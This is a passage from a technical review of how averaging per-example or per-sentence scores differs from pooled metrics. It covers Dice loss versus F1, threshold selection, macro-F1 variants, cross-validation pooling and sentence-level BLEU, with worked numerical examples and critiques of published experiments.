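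Many programs square the terms in the denominator, following a version from medical imaging. With $c=1$, the loss is $(1-p)^2/(2+p^2)$ on a positive example and $p^2/(1+p^2)$ on a negative one. The best $p$ is now usually between 0 and 1, and it passes one half only when $q$ exceeds about 0.56. For pooled F1, the best threshold is never above one half. The squared version therefore sets a higher threshold for flagging an example than accuracy does, and accuracy's threshold of one half is already too high for F1.

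The two losses also differ in the size of their gradients. If the model gives a positive example a probability of 0.01, the slope with respect to the network's raw output, before it becomes a probability, is about −0.99 for cross-entropy and about −0.01 for the squared Dice loss. Under Dice, a badly missed positive therefore has almost no influence on the next update. This flaw comes from the surrogate rather than from averaging ratios, but it affects any experiment that compares Dice with cross-entropy.

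### Smoothing constants that remove the bias

For precision, the only outcome that scores below 1 is a false positive, so averaged precision is $1-FP/((1+c)n)$. Pooled precision is $1-FP/P$, where $P$ is the number of examples flagged. The two are equal if

$$c=\frac{P}{n}-1,$$

which is Theorem 2. The constant is negative unless the model flags everything. For the tumour classifier it is 50/1,000 − 1 = −0.95. Each of the 20 false alarms then scores −19, the other 980 scans score 1, and the average is 0.60, the correct precision. (Theorem 1 is a close relative, in which the pooled precision contains the smoothing constant as well.)

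This is an identity between two values, and training needs more than that. The constant depends on $P$, which changes with every update. Suppose a program computes $c$, holds it fixed for one step and then recomputes it. Using smooth versions of the counts, the true gradient and the one that the program follows are

$$\nabla\!\left(1-\frac{FP}{P}\right)=-\frac{\nabla FP}{P}+\frac{FP}{P^2}\nabla P \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{\nabla FP}{P}.$$

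The missing term rewards flagging more. One more correct flag would raise the classifier's precision from 0.600 to 0.608 but leave the frozen loss unchanged. One more false alarm would lower precision by 0.012 but raise the frozen loss by 0.020. Repeating the freeze at every step doesn't restore the term, and the model can reach a perfect frozen score by flagging nothing. Differentiating through the constant would give the correct gradient, but only with $P$ and $FP$ for the whole data set, which averaging was supposed to make unnecessary. For recall, the equivalent constant is the share of actual positives minus one. The repair works there because the model cannot change that share.

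Yuan and colleagues contrast precision with Dice, whose bias they say no smoothing constant can resolve. The contrast comes from treating the two metrics differently. Pooled F1 equals $1 - E/S$, where $E$ is the number of errors and $S$ is the number of actual positives plus the number of predicted positives. Setting $c = S/n - 1$ makes averaged Dice equal pooled F1, as in Theorem 2. For the tumour classifier, $c$ is −0.91 and the average is 0.67. For both metrics, the constant corrects the value only if it changes with the model, not if it is fixed in advance. Freezing it for each training step again doesn't help, because the step then follows a rescaled gradient of accuracy.

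### Steps in opposite directions

The experiments cover three tasks. For paraphrase matching, the team fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to decide whether two sentences mean the same. They used the MRPC and QQP datasets, with three passes over the data and batches of 32. For named entity recognition, which marks the names of people, places and organisations in text, they used a multilingual BERT on German sentences. For translation, they trained a Transformer with cross-entropy on English and German. The Dice loss had squared denominators and a smoothing constant of 1.

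The researchers did not train any model on the pooled score, because its gradient is hard to compute on anything larger than a modest data set. Instead, they looked for indirect signs of harm, including how often the pooled and averaged scores moved in opposite directions from one measured training step to the next.

| | MRPC | QQP | GermEval 2014 | IWSLT 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Paraphrases | Paraphrases | German entities | Translation |
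| Data | 4,000 training pairs | 364,000 training pairs | 31,000 sentences | 210,000 sentence pairs |
| Steps in opposite directions | 59 of 115 | 46 of 100 | no count given | 77 of 195 |
| F1 after cross-entropy | 89.78 | 87.84 | 86.14 | |
| F1 after Dice loss | 89.00 | 87.39 | 82.61 | |

On MRPC and QQP, the two scores disagree at about half of the steps. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that optimising the average slows progress on the pooled score and may leave it well short of its best value. But two scores moving randomly and independently would also disagree about half the time. Once training has nearly converged, both scores mostly jitter, and these small random movements can have opposite signs even if the scores rose together over the whole run. Steps in which either score is unchanged also count as disagreements, which raises the total. In translation the share is 39%, clearly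 below half, so the two scores do tend to move together there.

Real conflict between the objectives should be rare on the paraphrase data. With an F1 near 0.9, extra flags raise F1 if more than 45% of them are correct, compared with 50% for accuracy, so the two metrics conflict only on flags whose success rate is between 45% and 50%. A disagreement rate of one half is far too high to come from these flags alone, unless most of the movement during training consists of the model becoming slightly more or less willing to flag. A useful control would have been the same count for two scores known to agree in the long run, such as F1 on two random halves of the data.

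The appendix lists 11 further MRPC runs with different models, batch sizes and learning rates (the size of each update). The share of opposite steps ranges from 26% to 54%, with no clear relation to the size of the bias. The row for the default settings has 55 such steps, not 59. Runs with batch sizes of 8 and 16 all have 98 comparisons, even though the smaller size takes twice as many updates per pass through the data. The models compared were therefore probably several updates apart.

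Those runs also show a larger bias in models with a lower training F1, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that this could point to a deeper causal link. Arithmetic is enough to explain it. With $c=1$, Theorem 3 gives

$$\bar{\mathcal F}-F_1=(1-F_1)\left(1-\frac{\text{actual}+\text{predicted positives}}{2n}\right),$$

so a model with a lower F1 has a larger gap unless it also flags many more examples. In the 11 runs, the gap and the training F1 add up to between 0.98 and 1.03, which means the gap is roughly $1-F_1$ under another name. In five runs the sum is above 1. That is impossible if both numbers come from the same hard decisions, so the team may have computed the gap from probabilities or at other moments of training.

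The researchers had expected batch size to matter, but they found no special effect. This agrees with the theory, because an average of single-example ratios has the same expected value at any batch size.

### Dice loss against cross-entropy

Cross-entropy produced the higher F1 in all three comparisons. This is indirect evidence about what the Dice loss optimises. If it optimised F1, it should beat a loss that doesn't, and if it only optimises accuracy, the two should score about the same. The gaps of 0.78 and 0.45 points on the paraphrase data fit the second possibility, but they are also hard to distinguish from chance. Yuan and colleagues tested MRPC on 408 sentence pairs, so 0.78 points is at most about six decisions if the two models flag similar numbers of pairs, and they report neither random seeds nor repeated runs.

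The appendix makes the MRPC result look even weaker. The six BERT runs with Dice at the two higher learning rates scored between 87.93 and 90.69, and three of them (90.18, 90.31 and 90.69) beat the cross-entropy score of 89.78. According to the text, Dice stayed worse than cross-entropy under every setting, but the table has no cross-entropy runs at the other settings. At the lowest learning rate, Dice reached only 82 or 83, which may reflect the weak slopes on missed positives.

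The gap of 3.53 points in entity recognition is too large to dismiss easily, but Theorem 3 does not explain it, because two losses that both aim at accuracy should tie. The team describes two versions of the Dice loss for this experiment. One sums over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a sentence before dividing, and the team says this is the loss they used. The other scores each token alone, and they call it ill-conditioned. Short sentences are filled with padding tokens to make all sentences equally long, and the token version counts each padding token as another negative example. In that version, the smoothing constant also raises the score of a correctly ignored token from 0 to 1. The sentence version has a similar weakness, because most sentences contain no entity of a given class, and the constant then determines the score. The team does not report separate results for the two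 versions. Macro-F1 levelled off at about 0.4 during training, but the final table lists 82.61, so the curve and the table presumably calculate F1 differently.

The program could have summed the numerators and denominators of the Dice loss across each batch of 32 and divided once. With the same network, smooth formula and data, this more direct test would have isolated the effect of averaging ratios.

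### The Dice loss in other text experiments

Earlier work had reported much better results for the loss that Yuan and colleagues criticised. In *Dice Loss for Data-imbalanced NLP Tasks*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2019) argued that cross-entropy targets accuracy, while most text tasks with rare positives are evaluated by F1, and that a loss based on Dice would close this gap between training objective and metric. With BERT, the Dice-based loss raised F1 from 88.0 to 88.71 on MRPC and from 91.3 to 91.92 on QQP. In entity recognition, gains over the baseline ranged from 0.1 points on CoNLL 2003, an English dataset, to 1.9 points on a Chinese dataset.

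The direction of these results is the opposite of the 2021 study's, but the absolute scores aren't comparable. The baselines are cited from earlier papers, so they may not have been rerun under the same conditions, and Li and colleagues tuned their own models on each data set. Their code page, *dice loss for NLP*, has entity recognition scripts for Dice and focal loss (a form of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the model already gets right), but not for standard cross-entropy. On CoNLL 2003, the released Dice script reaches 93.21, compared with 93.08 for focal loss.

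Li and colleagues ran a test that bears directly on Theorem 3. They changed the share of positives in the QQP training data and kept the same test set. If the Dice loss helps by targeting F1, its advantage should grow as positives become rarer. Instead, the gain over cross-entropy was 0.60 points with 50% positives, 0.62 with the original 37%, and only 0.14 with 21%. These appear to be single runs, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

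Another test seems to contradict the theorem. On two sentiment tasks judged by accuracy, plain Dice scored lower than cross-entropy (94.37 versus 94.90, and 54.63 versus 55.57). Li and colleagues concluded that Dice is not suited to accuracy. But their single-example formula is equivalent to accuracy for hard decisions, so the lower scores more likely come from the smooth version, which has a shifted threshold and weak slopes, or from chance. Li and colleagues also define a version that sums over a whole set of examples before dividing, but Theorem 3 does not apply to it.

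Their best results came from a self-adjusting version, which replaces $p$ by $(1-p)^{\alpha}p$ to reduce the influence of easy examples. Taken literally with $\alpha=1$, this formula is faulty because it gives a positive example its highest score at $p=0.5$ and a negative example a full score at $p=1$, the worst possible answer. A small $\alpha$ moves the peak for positives close to 1, and treating $(1-p)^\alpha$ as a fixed weight during each step avoids both problems. However it is implemented, the gains from this version are not evidence about averaged Dice without the adjustment.

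Systems also group decisions differently. *Query-Based Named Entity Recognition* (2019) sums the Dice loss over all the tokens of a sentence before dividing. In a sentence with no entity and a smoothing constant of 1, one false alarm lowers the score from 1 to 1/2, and a second lowers it only to 1/3. Because errors no longer lower the score by equal amounts, this loss does not reduce to accuracy, though it is still an average of ratios over sentences.

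There seems to be no direct replication of the 2021 experiments or published reply to them. Later comparisons of the losses found little advantage for Dice. Nemoto, Kitada and Iyatomi (2024), in *Majority or Minority*, averaged results over ten random seeds on CoNLL 2003 and obtained an F1 of 92.32 with the baseline loss and 92.56 with self-adjusting Dice. Focal loss, which does not imitate F1, reached 92.52. Golde, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?*, compared binary cross-entropy, Dice and several other losses in an otherwise fixed system. They concluded that a simple loss function is enough for strong performance if the training data are large and multilingual. They also chose the decision threshold on validation data, which can recover much of the F1 lost by training with a loss aimed at accuracy.

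The Dice loss did worse in other studies. Neither the plain nor the self-adjusting version beat cross-entropy in *Multitask Learning for Class-Imbalanced Discourse Classification* (2021). *AUC Maximization for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2022) reported that Dice struggled with rare entity types even with 1,000 training sentences, and attributed this to the small signal that so few positives provide. Dice's very weak slope on a missed positive would reduce that signal further.

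The theorem itself has had little visible influence. *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance* (2022) still described cross-entropy as mimicking accuracy and the Dice loss as an attempt to capture F1, and it explained the Dice loss with the formula for a single example.

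## F1 in classification with rare classes

A loss that reduces to accuracy does harm only if the classifier with the best accuracy differs from the one with the best F1, which is usually the case when positives are rare and hard to recognise.

Suppose a model assigns a 0.9 probability of being positive to 10 items, 0.4 to 20 items and 0.05 to 70 items, and that these probabilities are correct. The expected number of positives is 9 + 8 + 3.5 = 20.5. A program can flag nothing, the top group, the top two groups or everything.

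| Items flagged | Expected true positives | Expected false positives | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 79.5% | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 87.5% | 0.590 |
| 30 | 17 | 13 | 83.5% | 0.673 |
| 100 | 20.5 | 79.5 | 20.5% | 0.340 |

Accuracy is highest with 10 flags and F1 with 30. Flagging the middle group adds 8 true positives and 12 false alarms, which lowers accuracy by four points. But recall rises from 44% to 83% while precision falls from 90% to 57%, and F1 improves. (The table computes F1 from the expected counts. Averaging F1 over random draws of the labels would change these values by less than 0.01.)

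### Half of the best F1

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if a classifier's predicted probabilities are correct, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the highest achievable F1. Their proof compares F1 with and without a small group of borderline items. The rule can also be derived by replacing the F1 ratio with a weighted sum of errors, which leads to a training method too.

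Let $a$ be the number of actual positives, $m$ the number of flagged items and $\lambda$ a target for F1. A classifier reaches the target if

$$\frac{2\,TP}{a+m}\ge\lambda, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad 2\,TP-\lambda(a+m)\ge 0 .$$

The second form is a sum over items. Flagging an item that is positive with probability $p$ adds $2p-\lambda$ to the sum on average, and the term $-\lambda a$ is the same for every classifier. The sum is therefore largest when the classifier flags exactly the items with $p$ above $\lambda/2$. When $\lambda$ equals $F^*$, the best achievable F1, no classifier can make the sum positive, because its F1 would then exceed $F^*$. The best classifier makes the sum zero, so it maximises the sum, and its threshold is $F^*/2$.

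The same sum can be written in terms of errors:

$$2\,TP-\lambda(a+m)=2(1-\lambda)\,a-\big[(2-\lambda)\,FN+\lambda\,FP\big].$$

Maximising F1 is thus the same as minimising a weighted count of errors, in which a missed positive has weight $2-F^*$ and a false alarm has weight $F^*$. In the example, a miss counts about twice as much as a false alarm. If the best F1 were 0.2, a miss would count nine times as much, and if it were 1, the two would count equally, as they do in accuracy. Rarity alone therefore does not create a conflict, since a rare class that the model recognises almost perfectly has a threshold close to one half.

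Unlike F1, the weighted cost is separable, because its dependence on the whole data set is contained in the single number $\lambda$. This number is not known in advance, but a short iteration can find it by repeatedly setting the threshold to half the current F1. The classifier that is best for accuracy has an F1 of 0.590, so the first threshold is 0.295, which flags 30 items and gives an F1 of 0.673. The next threshold is 0.337, which flags the same 30 items, so the iteration stops. Starting from 100 flags gives an F1 of 0.340 and a threshold of 0.170, which also flags the same 30 items.

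F1 can't fall from one step to the next. If $\lambda$ is the current F1, the current classifier makes the sum zero, so the classifier that maximises the sum makes it at least zero and has an F1 of at least $\lambda$. When the classifier stops changing, no alternative can make the sum positive, so the current F1 is the highest possible.

Because the threshold depends on $F^*$, the right decision about one item depends on the others. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. If that is the highest probability in the batch, the program should flag the item. If there are many other items, all with a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, the threshold is about 1/3, and the program should not flag it.

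### Choosing the threshold after training

The simplest strategy is to train with cross-entropy and ignore F1 until training is finished. If an example is positive with probability $q$, its expected cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts exactly $q$. A sufficiently flexible model with enough data therefore learns correct probabilities, and applying the right threshold to them gives the best F1 any classifier could reach from the same inputs. The loss is still an average over examples, so mini-batch gradients are unbiased. The engineer can also use the same model for accuracy, F1 or another metric by moving the threshold.

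The predicted probabilities don't have to be correct, as long as more likely items get higher scores. If they are incorrect, the half-of-F1 rule no longer applies to the raw scores, but an engineer can try many thresholds on held-out data and keep the one with the highest F1.

Moving the classification threshold can change F1 a great deal. In *Exact Reformulation and Optimization for Direct Metric Optimization in Binary Imbalanced Classification*, Peng, Travadi and colleagues (2025) trained a network to detect credit card fraud with a cross-entropy loss that gave extra weight to the rare class. Its test F1 was 0.295 with a threshold of one half and 0.772 with a threshold chosen on the training data. Extra weight on the rare class inflates its predicted probabilities, so one half was likely to be a poor threshold for this model.

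Searching for the threshold with the highest F1 can pick one that works only by luck, which Lipton and colleagues call a winner's curse. Suppose 1% of items are positive and the scores carry no information. Flagging everything then gives the best expected F1, about 0.02. But if the highest-scoring item happens to be positive, flagging only that item gives a higher F1 on any data set of fewer than about 10,000 items. Accuracy is much less vulnerable, because the chance of choosing the wrong threshold from a fixed set shrinks exponentially as the data grow. For F1, the number of positives in the held-out data matters more than its total size.

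### Building F1 into training

Changing the decision threshold moves the cutoff but leaves the model's ranking of examples unchanged. If the model is too simple to learn the true probabilities, training with cross-entropy may produce a ranking that gives a poor F1 at every threshold.

Consider 100 items, 20 of them positive, and a model that can use only one of two yes-or-no measurements. Measurement X is "yes" for 8 items, all positive. Measurement Y is "yes" for 40 items, 18 of them positive. The lowest average cross-entropy is 0.356 with X and 0.363 with Y, so training selects X. But the best F1 is 16/28 = 0.571 with X and 36/60 = 0.600 with Y. Minimizing the weighted cost would select Y. With $\lambda=0.6$, a miss has weight 1.4 and a false alarm has weight 0.6, so the total is 12 × 1.4 = 16.8 for X and 2 × 1.4 + 22 × 0.6 = 16.0 for Y.

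*Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) argues against thresholding with a two-dimensional data set. The best straight boundary for a relative of F1 on this data set isn't parallel to the boundary from ordinary training, so shifting the ordinary boundary can't produce it. The paper's method, METRO, trains a model on a smooth version of the weighted cost for each of many values of $\lambda$ and keeps the one that scores best on the metric. A faster variant uses binary search, raising $\lambda$ if the target seems attainable and lowering it if not. For any fixed $\lambda$, the cost is an average over examples, so ordinary mini-batches work without a batch-to-population gap, and only the choice of $\lambda$ requires the pooled score.

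Mao and colleagues also prove that, with enough data for the model's complexity and a surrogate that suits the model, the result is close to the best this type of model can achieve. Earlier guarantees for thresholding assumed a model with unlimited flexibility. For such a model, the two strategies lead to the same classifier, so the practical reason to use METRO is that real models and data are limited.

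Their experiments used a small image network and two classes from each data set, with five runs per method:

| Test F1 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.900 | 0.927 | 0.968 |
| Standard training, then a tuned threshold | 0.904 | 0.932 | 0.968 |
| Weighted loss and a tuned threshold | 0.919 | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| METRO | 0.936 | 0.941 | 0.971 |

METRO has the highest score in every column. Its lead over threshold tuning is 3.2 points on CIFAR-10, but only 0.9 and 0.3 points on the other two datasets, which is about the size of the variation between runs. The experiments also provide little evidence about rare classes, and Mao and colleagues leave more imbalanced data to future work.

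The size of the CIFAR-10 gain is puzzling. With an F1 near 0.93, the penalty is about 1.07 for a miss and 0.93 for a false alarm, so nearly the same classifier should maximise both F1 and accuracy. The surrogate loss may explain the gain. Mao and colleagues add a constant to every penalty to keep them all non-negative. This doesn't affect the weighted count of errors, but it makes the smooth loss penalise very confident scores. That resembles label smoothing, a common way to reduce overfitting, and could improve any metric. A comparison using the same constant but equal penalties for both errors would show whether the constant explains the gain.

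### Exact reformulation

Peng and colleagues also train for F1 itself, but without a smooth substitute for the decisions. They give each example an extra variable $s$ between 0 and 1 to represent its decision, and compute F1 from these variables. If $f$ is the model's probability and $t$ the threshold, they tie the two together with the constraint

$$s+\max(s+f-t-1,\,0)-\max(s+f-t,\,0)=0 .$$

Unless $f$ equals $t$, this holds only if $s$ is 1 when $f$ is above $t$ and 0 when $f$ is below. For $f=0.7$ and $t=0.5$, setting $s=1$ gives $1+0.2-1.2=0$, while $s=0$ gives $-0.2$. A step function would express the same condition but has a slope of zero. The left side of this constraint has a nonzero slope in $f$ whenever $s$ and $f$ are on opposite sides of the threshold, so gradient descent can correct the disagreement. In practice, the program relaxes each equation to an inequality, which leaves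 the best solution unchanged, and penalizes violations more heavily as training proceeds.

The team compared this method with several others on four data sets, with ten runs each. All the thresholds below come from the training data.

| F1 | Card fraud | Eye photographs | Drug side effects in text | Bone X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, weighted cross-entropy | 0.835 | 0.620 | 0.810 | 0.366 |
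| Training set, exact reformulation | 1.000 | 0.651 | 0.851 | 0.578 |
| Test set, weighted cross-entropy | 0.772 | 0.588 | 0.797 | 0.483 |
| Test set, smoothed F1 loss | 0.762 | 0.415 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Test set, exact reformulation | 0.768 | 0.585 | 0.823 | 0.570 |

The exact method has the highest training F1 on all four data sets, so it does optimise F1, but on the test sets it beats every competitor only on the text data. On card fraud, the network fitted its training data perfectly, so accuracy and F1 no longer conflicted, and the method did no better than weighted cross-entropy on new data. For the text and images, Peng and colleagues trained only a linear layer on features from a large pretrained network. Direct optimisation should help a model this restricted, which fits the result on the text but not on the eye photographs.

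The X-ray column is a poor test of any method. In a related experiment on the same data, a classifier that found about 97% of the positives had a precision of 0.07 on the training set and 0.49 on the test set. Positives must therefore be far more common in the test set than in the training set. Flagging nearly every test image would give an F1 of about 0.65, well above both weighted cross-entropy and the exact method. The smoothed F1 loss has the highest test score on the X-rays, but its score of 0.415 on the eye photographs is roughly what flagging every image would give.

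The same approach can enforce constraints, which is useful for tasks that require a minimum precision. Peng and colleagues tried to maximize recall while keeping precision at or above 0.9. On new examples from the text data, the exact method had a precision of 0.876, just below the target, and found 77% of the positives. Focal loss met the target but found only 18%. No method met the target reliably across the four test sets.

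The main drawback of the exact method is that it can't handle large data sets in its current form, because it needs one variable and one constraint per example and uses the full training set at every step. Tuning a threshold takes much less computation, and on this evidence it should be the first thing to try. Training for F1 is worth the extra computation mainly if the model is simple for its task and the gain holds up on new data.

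### Several labels at once

In many tasks, an item can have several labels, such as the subject terms of an article. Micro-F1 is computed from counts pooled over all items and labels. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the labels, as it does for classes, and instance-F1 averages the F1 scores of the items. The best decisions for the same probabilities can differ between these metrics. The optimal threshold for micro-F1 is half of the best pooled score for every label, while the optimal threshold for macro-F1 is set separately for each label.

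Lipton and colleagues trained a model to tag biomedical abstracts with any of 26,853 terms. For "Humans", the best F1 was 0.916 and the threshold was half that, 0.458. For "Platypus", the model had almost no useful information. Its best F1 was about 0.0005, so the threshold was about 0.0002, and the model attached the term to more than a third of the test documents. This is correct for macro-F1, because flagging every item maximises expected F1 when a model can't tell the items apart. With micro-F1, the much higher shared threshold would have excluded the term. Macro-averaging can hide the problem because the overall score also includes thousands of labels on which the model does better.

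Macro-F1 also gives rare labels more influence than its equal weights suggest. Suppose one label applies to half of the items and another to a tenth. A classifier that assigns both labels to every item gets F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.18, for an average of 0.42. Perfecting the common label raises the average to 0.59, but perfecting the rare one raises it to 0.83 because its score starts lower.

In *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Multi-Label Learning*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) extend the weighted-cost method to multi-label classification, where $l$ labels have $2^l$ possible combinations. They prove that their surrogate splits into parts computable in time proportional to $l$, and report that the method outperforms recent smooth losses on the image collection MS-COCO and the news collection Reuters-21578. For macro-F1, if the model can adjust each label independently,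 the problem separates into one binary problem per label.

Mohri and Zhong make the error this report describes when they define the population version of instance-F1. They replace the terms in each numerator and denominator with their expected values, which gives the same formula as micro-F1. But as the dataset grows, instance-F1 approaches the mean of the per-item ratios, not the ratio of the means. A guarantee for the pooled formula therefore applies to micro-F1 but not, in general, to instance-F1.

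### Two formulas called macro-F1

Even if researchers agree to average over classes, they may not be computing the same number. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under one name. With $P_k$ and $R_k$ for the precision and recall of class $k$, and $\bar P$ and $\bar R$ for their averages over $K$ classes, the formulas are

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2\bar P\bar R}{\bar P+\bar R}.$$

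The first formula averages the F1 scores of the classes, and the second computes an F1 from their average precision and average recall. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) traces an early mention of the second to a 2009 paper by Marina Sokolova and Guy Lapalme and lists several later papers that used it. The second formula can't be split into separate contributions from each class, because it multiplies each class's precision by the recall of every other class.

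Opitz and Burst proved that the second score is never lower than the first and can exceed it by as much as 0.5. The two agree only if precision equals recall in every class. In one of their examples, a classifier assigns 10,200 items to two classes and gets 200 right. All 10,000 errors are class B items that it puts in class A.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.0196 |
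| Class B | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0196 |
| Average | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.0196 |

The average of the F1 scores is 0.0196, but the F1 of the averages is 0.505. If the classifier made 5,000 errors in each direction instead, both formulas would give 0.0196. The F1 of the averages is thus higher when a classifier makes its errors in one direction.

Differences this large require an extreme classifier. In simulations with classifiers that were right more often than chance, Opitz and Burst found gaps of up to about 2 points when class sizes were unequal. Gaps that size can still change the ranking of two closely matched systems, and they give an example of two classifiers that the two formulas rank in opposite orders. They recommend averaging the F1 scores, since researchers usually choose macro-F1 to weight every class equally, and ask that papers at least state which formula they use.

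### Averaging F1 over cross-validation folds

Cross-validation can introduce an unintended average. The researcher divides the data into, say, ten parts, called folds, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until every fold has been the test set. This produces ten sets of counts, which the researcher has to combine.

Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, showed how much F1 depends on the method of combining results across folds. They tested a text classifier using four-fold cross-validation on 1,504 documents, only 15 of them positive.

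| Fold | Positives | True positives | False positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 50% |

Averaging the four folds' F1 scores gives 69%. Averaging precision and recall first and then computing F1 gives 73%. Pooling the counts gives 28/48, or 58%. The average F1 is higher than the pooled F1 here because the folds with the most false alarms have the lowest F1 and the largest denominators, so the covariance between F1 and its denominator is negative.

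The average can also be too low. In another example from Forman and Scholz, the classifier flagged nothing in one of four folds, which made precision undefined. Counting that fold as zero gives an average F1 of 67%, and leaving it out gives 89%. The pooled score is 77% and needs no special rule for the undefined fold. Forman and Scholz point out that counting such folds as zero favours classifiers that flag more freely, since those classifiers are less likely to flag nothing in a fold.

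In a million simulated runs of ten-fold cross-validation, using classifiers whose true F1 was known, pooling the counts across folds gave an almost unbiased estimate. The other methods had noticeable errors, which were largest when positives were rare or the classifier was weak. A fold of 100 items with 1% positives contains about one positive, so its F1 is as unreliable as that of a very small batch.

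Forman and Scholz recommend pooling the folds for F1 but averaging over them for the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. Pooling works for F1 because counts from different models can be added. But AUC depends on comparing raw scores, and each fold has its own trained model. Two models may rank items equally well while using different scales, so their scores can't be compared. In one test by Forman and Scholz, the AUC averaged 92% over four folds but fell to 80% when they merged the scores into one list.

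## BLEU in machine translation

BLEU, the best-known automatic score for translations, is designed to pool its counts over a whole test set. But training usually needs a score for each sentence, and BLEU works badly on single sentences. To get around this, researchers have smoothed the sentence score, replaced it, or scored whole batches at once. A 2025 paper argues instead that averaged sentence scores measure quality better than the pooled score does.

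### From matching phrases to a corpus score

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed the metric in *BLEU* (2002) so that developers could check daily changes to a system without waiting weeks for human judges. A test set can contain several human translations, called references, for each sentence.

BLEU is based on precision, the share of output words that also appear in a reference translation. Plain precision can give a bad translation a high score. If the output is the word "the" seven times and the reference is "The cat is on the mat", all seven words appear in the reference, so the precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips each word's count to the highest number of times the word occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice, so the precision drops to 2/7. BLEU also calculates clipped precision for phrases of two, three and four words, which rewards fluent word order as well as the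 right vocabulary.

For each phrase length from one to four words, BLEU adds up the clipped matches over all sentences and divides by the total number of phrases of that length in the output, which gives four pooled precisions, $p_1$ to $p_4$. Precision falls roughly exponentially as phrases get longer, so single words would dominate an ordinary average. BLEU therefore uses the geometric mean, the fourth root of the product.

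Precision does not punish omissions. The output "of the" has perfect precision for single words and for two-word phrases if a reference contains those words in that order, even if the reference is 18 words long. Recall would be the usual remedy, but it fails when there are several references, because a good translation uses one of several possible synonyms and not all of them. Papineni and colleagues used a brevity penalty. With $c$ for the total length of the output and $r$ for the total length of the references,

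$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4},\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\ge r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c<r.\end{cases}$$

If a sentence has several references, $r$ uses the length of the one closest in length to the output. Output that is too long needs no separate penalty, since the extra words already lower the precision.

### Why one sentence often scores zero

A geometric mean is zero if any of its factors is zero, so a sentence with no matching four-word phrase has a BLEU of zero, however good it is otherwise. Suppose a test set has two sentences, and each output is as long as its reference.

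| Matches | Sentence A (10 words) | Sentence B (20 words) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 7 of 10 | 15 of 20 | 22 of 30 |
| Two-word phrases | 4 of 9 | 10 of 19 | 14 of 28 |
| Three-word phrases | 2 of 8 | 7 of 18 | 9 of 26 |
| Four-word phrases | 0 of 7 | 5 of 17 | 5 of 24 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.461 | 0.403 |

The average of the two sentence scores is 0.230, little more than half of the pooled score. Sentence A's zero is a bigger problem for training than the low average, because a candidate with no correct words would also score zero. The reward therefore does not favor the better candidate.

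The common fix, add-one smoothing, adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of each precision. Sentence A then has precisions of 8/11, 5/10, 3/9 and 1/8 and a score of 0.351. (Some versions leave the single-word precision unsmoothed.) The added constant has side effects, as it does for Dice. A ten-word output with no correct words scores 0.11, and a four-word output with no correct words scores 0.30 if its reference also has four words.

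Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared seven ways of smoothing. All seven agreed better with human judgements of single sentences than the unsmoothed score did. But when Chen and Cherry used the scores to tune translation systems with few adjustable weights, the choice of score, including the unsmoothed one, made no significant difference. Their tuning method weighted each sentence by the length of its reference. This removes much of the difference between averaging and pooling, because the reference length, which the model cannot change, is close to the denominator of the precision.

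Pooling over a few dozen sentences may also remove most of the gap between batch and population BLEU. Papineni and colleagues scored three commercial systems and two human translators on 500 sentences, and then again on 20 blocks of 25. The average block score was 0.001 to 0.003 below the 500-sentence score, and the ranking was the same.

### Too long in one place, too short in another

The brevity penalty creates a second difference between sentence and corpus scores, which smoothing the precisions does not remove. Suppose two references have 20 words each and the outputs have 15 and 25 words. The total lengths are equal, so the corpus penalty is 1. The sentence penalties are $e^{1-20/15}=0.717$ for the short output and 1 for the long one, which average 0.858. Papineni and colleagues computed the penalty over the whole corpus because averaging sentence penalties would have harshly penalized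 small length deviations in short sentences.

Scoring by sentence also changes how extra words affect the score. Suppose the outputs have 15 and 20 words and each reference has 20. The total is five words short, so the corpus penalty is 0.867. Adding five words to the second sentence would bring the corpus penalty to 1. Even if all five were wrong, this gain would almost offset the loss of precision, and corpus BLEU would fall by only 0.3%. If one were correct, corpus BLEU would rise. But the second sentence is already as long as its reference, so its own penalty can't improve, and five wrong words would lower its sentence BLEU by 21%. Training on sentence scores therefore does little to encourage sentences longer than their references, even when the output as a whole is too short.

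### What sentence-level tuning did

Before neural networks became standard, translation systems ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of scores, such as those for fluency and for the match between source and target phrases. Engineers tuned the weights on a small set of sentences. Systems tuned with PRO, a popular tuning program, tended to produce translations that were too short. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012) investigated why in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*.

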